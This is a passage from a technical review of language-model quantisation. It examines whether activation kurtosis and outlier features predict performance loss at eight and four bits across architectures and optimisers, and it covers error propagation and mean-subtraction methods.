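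Another experiment tested whether low rank explains why some small models get worse late in training. Pythia-14M's loss rose near the end, just as the rank of its unembedding matrix dropped. A nearly identical OLMo-style model showed neither change. Training that model with smaller batches and less data made its rank much lower, but its loss still didn't rise, so low rank alone was not enough to cause the rise in loss.

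Training settings may cause both the lost rank and the outliers. Weak weight decay lowered the rank of the unembedding matrix in Kulkarni and colleagues' models, and it enlarged massive activations in Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models. Both effects could therefore occur in one model without either causing the other.

### An experiment that would decide

The SOAP and Shampoo optimizers made tokens more alike while greatly reducing outlier features, so tokens don't need outlier features to become alike. The opposite test, keeping tokens distinct under Adam, is less conclusive because scaling down the residual branches reduced token correlation and kurtosis but also reduced the effect of each weight update.

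A better experiment would take a small Adam-trained model saved before its outliers form and continue training three copies on the same data. One would train normally, one with a penalty on the similarity between tokens, and one with a penalty on kurtosis. All three would keep their skip connections, so the penalties' gradients should reach the weights that need to change.

A model could lower an ordinary similarity penalty just by shrinking its outlier columns. Scaling all the columns to the same size before computing the cosines would prevent this. Both penalties should leave out the first token, which could otherwise dominate kurtosis. Researchers would then record kurtosis and the scaled cosine every few steps, using several random seeds, and compare the copies at equal loss.

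If similar tokens cause outlier features, the similarity penalty should lower kurtosis, while the kurtosis penalty should leave token similarity unchanged. If outlier features make the rest of the tokens' representations more alike, the kurtosis penalty should lower the scaled cosine, and the similarity penalty should have little effect on kurtosis. If each penalty changes only its own target, the two measures probably usually agree because of a common cause, such as weight decay or the learning rate. If each penalty lowers both measures, similarity and outliers reinforce each other, and which comes first would matter less than which is easier to control.

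## Does low kurtosis mean a model survives low precision?

Low kurtosis is a good sign that a model will keep its performance at eight-bit precision. It is a less reliable guide at four bits, especially for comparing models trained with different optimisers, because later layers can amplify the rounding errors of earlier ones.

### Fifteen models in eight bits

The main evidence that low kurtosis means a model survives low precision comes from 125-million-parameter models that He et al. trained on about 12 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. They trained three architectures with five settings each, then rounded the weights and activations to eight bits, except in the unembedding layer.

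Each setting after the default modifies the one before it. The second removes dropout, the third also raises the peak learning rate from 0.0004 to 0.001, and the fourth also raises Adam's ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. The last replaces Adam with SOAP and returns ε to 10⁻⁸. The table lists the models in order of kurtosis, averaged over layers after training.

| Architecture | Setting | Kurtosis | Perplexity before rounding | Perplexity after rounding | Increase |
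|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 | 0.16 |
| Outlier Protected | Default | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 | 0.37 |
| Gated attention | Default | 4.5 | 15.63 | 16.2 | 0.6 |
| Pre-Norm | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 | 1.63 |
| Outlier Protected | Larger ε | 6.0 | 14.89 | 15.62 | 0.73 |
| Outlier Protected | No dropout | 7.1 | 15.15 | 15.78 | 0.63 |
| Outlier Protected | Higher learning rate | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 | 0.64 |
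| Gated attention | Larger ε | 16.0 | 14.78 | 15.54 | 0.76 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 | 0.99 |
| Pre-Norm | Default | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 | 47.4 |
| Gated attention | No dropout | 28.8 | 15.08 | 18.7 | 3.6 |
| Gated attention | Higher learning rate | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 | 2.05 |
| Pre-Norm | Larger ε | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 | 201.0 |
| Pre-Norm | No dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 | 90.4 |
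| Pre-Norm | Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 | 43.6 |

The rank correlation between kurtosis and the increase in perplexity is 0.89. Perplexity rose by less than 2 points in every model with a kurtosis below 20, and by 2 to 201 points in those above 25.

Among the four Pre-Norm models trained with Adam, lower kurtosis did not always go with lower perplexity after rounding. Raising Adam's ε lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6, but perplexity after rounding rose from 59.0 to 216.2. These perplexities are noisy, though. He et al. rounded each model three times, using different data each time to set the scales, and the standard deviation for the larger-ε model was 87.5.

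Pre-Norm with SOAP had a kurtosis of 5.1 but lost more than twice as much when quantised as the Outlier Protected model, which had a kurtosis of 12.0. The standard deviations were only 0.12 and 0.01, so noise in the rounding doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that an average over layers can hide a single bad layer. Another is that kurtosis describes the residual stream, whereas quantisation also rounds activations inside the sub-blocks.

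The model with the lowest kurtosis isn't always the best to use. With its default settings, the Outlier Protected model had a kurtosis of 3.6 and a perplexity of 16.01 after rounding. A higher learning rate raised kurtosis to 12.0 but gave a better perplexity after rounding, 15.60, because the model was better before rounding.

### Six optimisers in four bits

Vlassis and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied the optimiser. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP, Scion and PSGD. Scion is a relative of Muon, and PSGD, like Shampoo, transforms each gradient with two matrices. At each size, they chose checkpoints with the same validation loss so that no optimiser started with an advantage. They then rounded the weights and inputs of every linear layer to four bits.

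The table gives average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 33%. The full-precision figures come from separately tuned models, not the matched checkpoints, so the drops in accuracy are approximate.

| Optimiser | 760M, full precision | 760M, four bits | 1.5B, full precision | 1.5B, four bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 63.90 | 59.22 | 67.93 | 62.51 |
| Muon | 64.63 | 50.00 | 69.19 | 47.75 |
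| PSGD | 61.47 | 52.11 | – | – |
| Scion | 63.82 | 53.74 | – | – |
| Shampoo | 63.05 | 59.26 | 68.16 | 63.88 |
| SOAP | 62.27 | 46.22 | – | – |

Muon had the lowest max-median ratio and Shampoo the highest, so the ratio would have predicted the opposite result. Across the 760-million-parameter models, neither the ratio nor kurtosis correlated much with four-bit accuracy. The ratio rose with the learning rate under all six optimisers, so it may still be useful for comparing models trained with the same optimiser, but the matched checkpoints don't test this.

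Models trained with Muon lost more accuracy at four-bit precision as they got larger. Their full-precision accuracy rose steadily from 45% to 69%, but their four-bit accuracy peaked at 50.6% in the 500-million-parameter model. The evidence for Shampoo is less clear. It had the best four-bit accuracy at 350 million parameters and above, but at 760 million its lead over AdamW was only 0.04 points. At 500 million it had the best accuracy but also the worst test loss.

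### How rounding errors grow

To explain these results, Vlassis and colleagues followed the error from layer to layer. Let f be what a layer computes in the original network, and f_q what it computes after rounding. Its input is h in the original network and h_q in the rounded one, because earlier layers have already introduced errors. The error in the layer's output is

$$f_q(h_q)-f(h)=a+b$$

where a is the effect of the wrong input and b is the effect of rounding this layer:

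$$a=\tfrac12\big[f_q(h_q)-f_q(h)+f(h_q)-f(h)\big]$$

$$b=\tfrac12\big[f_q(h_q)-f(h_q)+f_q(h)-f(h)\big]$$

Each is an average of two differences, because the size of each effect depends on whether the input or the layer changes first. Dividing the total error by the length of the correct output and squaring gives

$$R=A+B+C,\qquad A=\frac{\|a\|^2}{\|f(h)\|^2},\quad B=\frac{\|b\|^2}{\|f(h)\|^2},\quad C=\frac{2\langle a,b\rangle}{\|f(h)\|^2}$$

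A is the error inherited from earlier layers, B is the newly added error, and C is positive if the two reinforce each other and negative if they partly cancel. Outlier metrics are relevant only to B, because a large coordinate increases the new rounding error but doesn't determine how later layers change it.

The gain, A divided by the previous layer's R, measures how much a layer enlarges the error it receives. For a linear layer, it depends mostly on whether the weights stretch the error more than they stretch the signal. Suppose a layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. If the signal is (0, 10) and the error is (1, 0), the relative error is 10%. After the layer, the signal is (0, 5) and the error is (2, 0), so the relative error is four times larger, at 40%, and the gain is 4² = 16. An error of (0, 1) would have stayed at 10%, with a gain of 1.

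Gains compound with depth, so a network that rounds each layer more accurately can still end with a larger error. If the interaction term is zero, a 20-layer network that adds a 2% error at every layer and has a gain of 1.2 would end with a relative error of 27%. With a 4% error per layer and a gain of 1, it would end with 18%.

In the 760-million-parameter models, the inherited error made up most of R at nearly every layer. Muon had the highest gain in the linear layers, while AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest. R at the end of the network correlated strongly with four-bit accuracy.

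This account of where the error comes from is convincing, but R cannot replace kurtosis as an early warning, because computing R requires running the rounded model, whose accuracy can then be measured directly. Vlassis and colleagues also do not explain why training with Muon leads to weights that enlarge errors.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the difference probably comes from the number of bits. For a row of 768 normally distributed values with no outliers, divided by its largest magnitude before rounding, the typical rounding error is about 0.8% of the values' size in eight bits and 14% in four. An ordinary layer adds so little error in eight bits that outliers can make most of the difference between models, but in four bits every layer adds a substantial error, and the gain matters much more. This would fit SOAP's results, which were among the best in the eight-bit test and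 the worst at 760 million parameters in the four-bit test.

Vlassis and colleagues measured the ratio and kurtosis at the output of the last block, whereas He and colleagues averaged kurtosis over layers. He and colleagues rarely found extreme outliers in the last block, so a low ratio there doesn't rule out outliers in the middle of a Muon-trained model.

Architecture may also have affected the result. All the models in the four-bit study normalised their queries and keys, as the Outlier Protected block does. If this kept their outliers mild, other differences between optimisers would have mattered more.

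Park and colleagues tested four-bit rounding on models with a very wide range of kurtosis. The table gives perplexity for their 1.4-billion-parameter models, all with four-bit weights. Before rounding, perplexity was between 11.2 and 12.3. For the last column, they also applied a Hadamard transform inside the feed-forward layers. This fixed rotation spreads large values over many coordinates.

| Model | Excess kurtosis | Eight-bit activations | Four-bit activations | Four-bit activations, Hadamard |
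|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon and both architectural changes | 0.04 | 12.2 | 19.4 | 13.4 |
| Muon and single-scale RMSNorm | 66.69 | 12.4 | 43.3 | 33.7 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 | 14.8 | about 1,000,000 | 24.5 |
| Muon and embedding matrices | 703.23 | 14.8 | 99.7 | 22.1 |
| Muon | 1,575.12 | 13.8 | 934.3 | 15.7 |
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 21.6 | about 100,000 | about 30,000 |

With four-bit activations and no rotation, models with lower kurtosis mostly had lower perplexity. The exception was the model that also used Muon for its embeddings, which had the highest perplexity despite a kurtosis far below Adam's. Kurtosis can therefore be informative at four bits when the differences are this large. But rotating the activations changed the order. The model that used Muon alone, with a kurtosis of 1,575, then reached a perplexity of 15.7, while the model with a kurtosis of 67 reached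 33.7. Engineers who plan to rotate activations before rounding can't rely on kurtosis measured without the rotation.

The two four-bit studies also have conflicting results for Muon. It lost less performance than Adam in Park and colleagues' models but far more in Vlassis and colleagues' models. The quantisation method seems to make a large difference. When Vlassis and colleagues trained with four-bit weights and activations from the start, using a Hadamard transform, the 1.5-billion-parameter Muon model scored only 2.1 points below its full-precision version. The drop was 1.1 points for AdamW and 0.8 for Shampoo.

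*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) found that rounding only the weights of Pythia-70M to four bits raised perplexity by almost the same amount with Muon (10.96%) as with AdamW (11.12%). Sander, Jalaian and Dasari reported in *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) that fine-tuning with Muon made models more robust, but they later warned readers not to rely on this result because both groups of models had used AdamW.

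### Weights can fail separately

Activation kurtosis can't show whether the weights will survive rounding. Armstrong (2026), in *When Flat Minima Fail*, rounded the weights of all 154 Pythia-160M checkpoints and left the activations alone. Eight-bit rounding never raised perplexity by as much as 1%. Four-bit rounding raised it by 11% at step 70,000 and by 517% at the end of training, although full-precision perplexity hardly changed between those two points.

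The excess kurtosis of the weights peaked at 27.9 near step 87,000 and then fell to 3.3, so the weights became less outlier-prone while the four-bit damage grew. This result comes from one small model, and Armstrong deliberately used a simple rounding method that does not compensate for errors. But it shows that a model can work in eight bits and be unusable in four for reasons unrelated to outliers.

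The learning rate schedule may also affect how well a model survives low precision. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that lowering the rate near the end of training makes rounding the weights more harmful. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant rate and averaged the weights of several checkpoints. After rounding to three bits, the averaged model matched or beat one trained with the usual decay.

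### What the shared mean costs in four-bit training

Removing outliers during training gives a more direct estimate of the harm they do. Cao and colleagues did this by subtracting the average token from the activations before rounding, then rounding the average and the remainder separately. For an activation matrix X with average token μ and a weight matrix W, the layer computes

$$\hat Y=\mathbf 1\,\big(Q(\mu)\,Q(W)\big)+Q(X-\mathbf 1\mu)\,Q(W)$$

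where Q means rounding to four bits and **1** is a column of ones that copies the average to every token.

Matrix A, the earlier example with a large third column, shows why this helps. Its first token is (0.3, −0.5, 9.1, 0.2). On a simple four-bit scale from −7 to 7, this becomes (0, 0, 7, 0), which loses everything except the outlier. Subtracting the average token leaves about (0.30, −0.65, 0.08, −0.05), which becomes (3, −7, 1, −1). Rounding the average still erases its small entries, but the differences between tokens survive.

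Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on 100 billion tokens with four-bit weights, activations and gradients. They compared their method with one from Nvidia that uses a Hadamard transform. The loss gap is the percentage by which the training loss exceeded that of 16-bit training.

| Method | Training loss | Loss gap | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit training | 2.780 | – | 51.03 |
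| Plain four-bit | 2.855 | 2.70% | 49.77 |
| Hadamard | 2.837 | 2.05% | 50.05 |
| Mean subtraction | 2.813 | 1.19% | 50.14 |
| Both | 2.806 | 0.94% | 50.30 |

Subtracting the mean closed 56% of the gap between plain four-bit and 16-bit training, while the Hadamard transform closed 24%. The method subtracts the mean from both activations and gradients, but in the example Cao and colleagues measured, it only reduced the gradients' rounding error from 13.6% to 13.5%, so most of the benefit probably came from subtracting the activations' mean. This supports the mean-bias account, since removing only what the tokens share worked better than spreading out all the large values.

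Mean subtraction helped less in a 7-billion-parameter model that uses only part of its network for each token. The loss gap was 1.03% with plain four-bit training, 1.10% with the Hadamard transform and 0.81% with mean subtraction. Subtracting the mean closed only about a fifth of the gap, so most of it must have had another cause. Both sets of training runs simulated four-bit arithmetic on older hardware.
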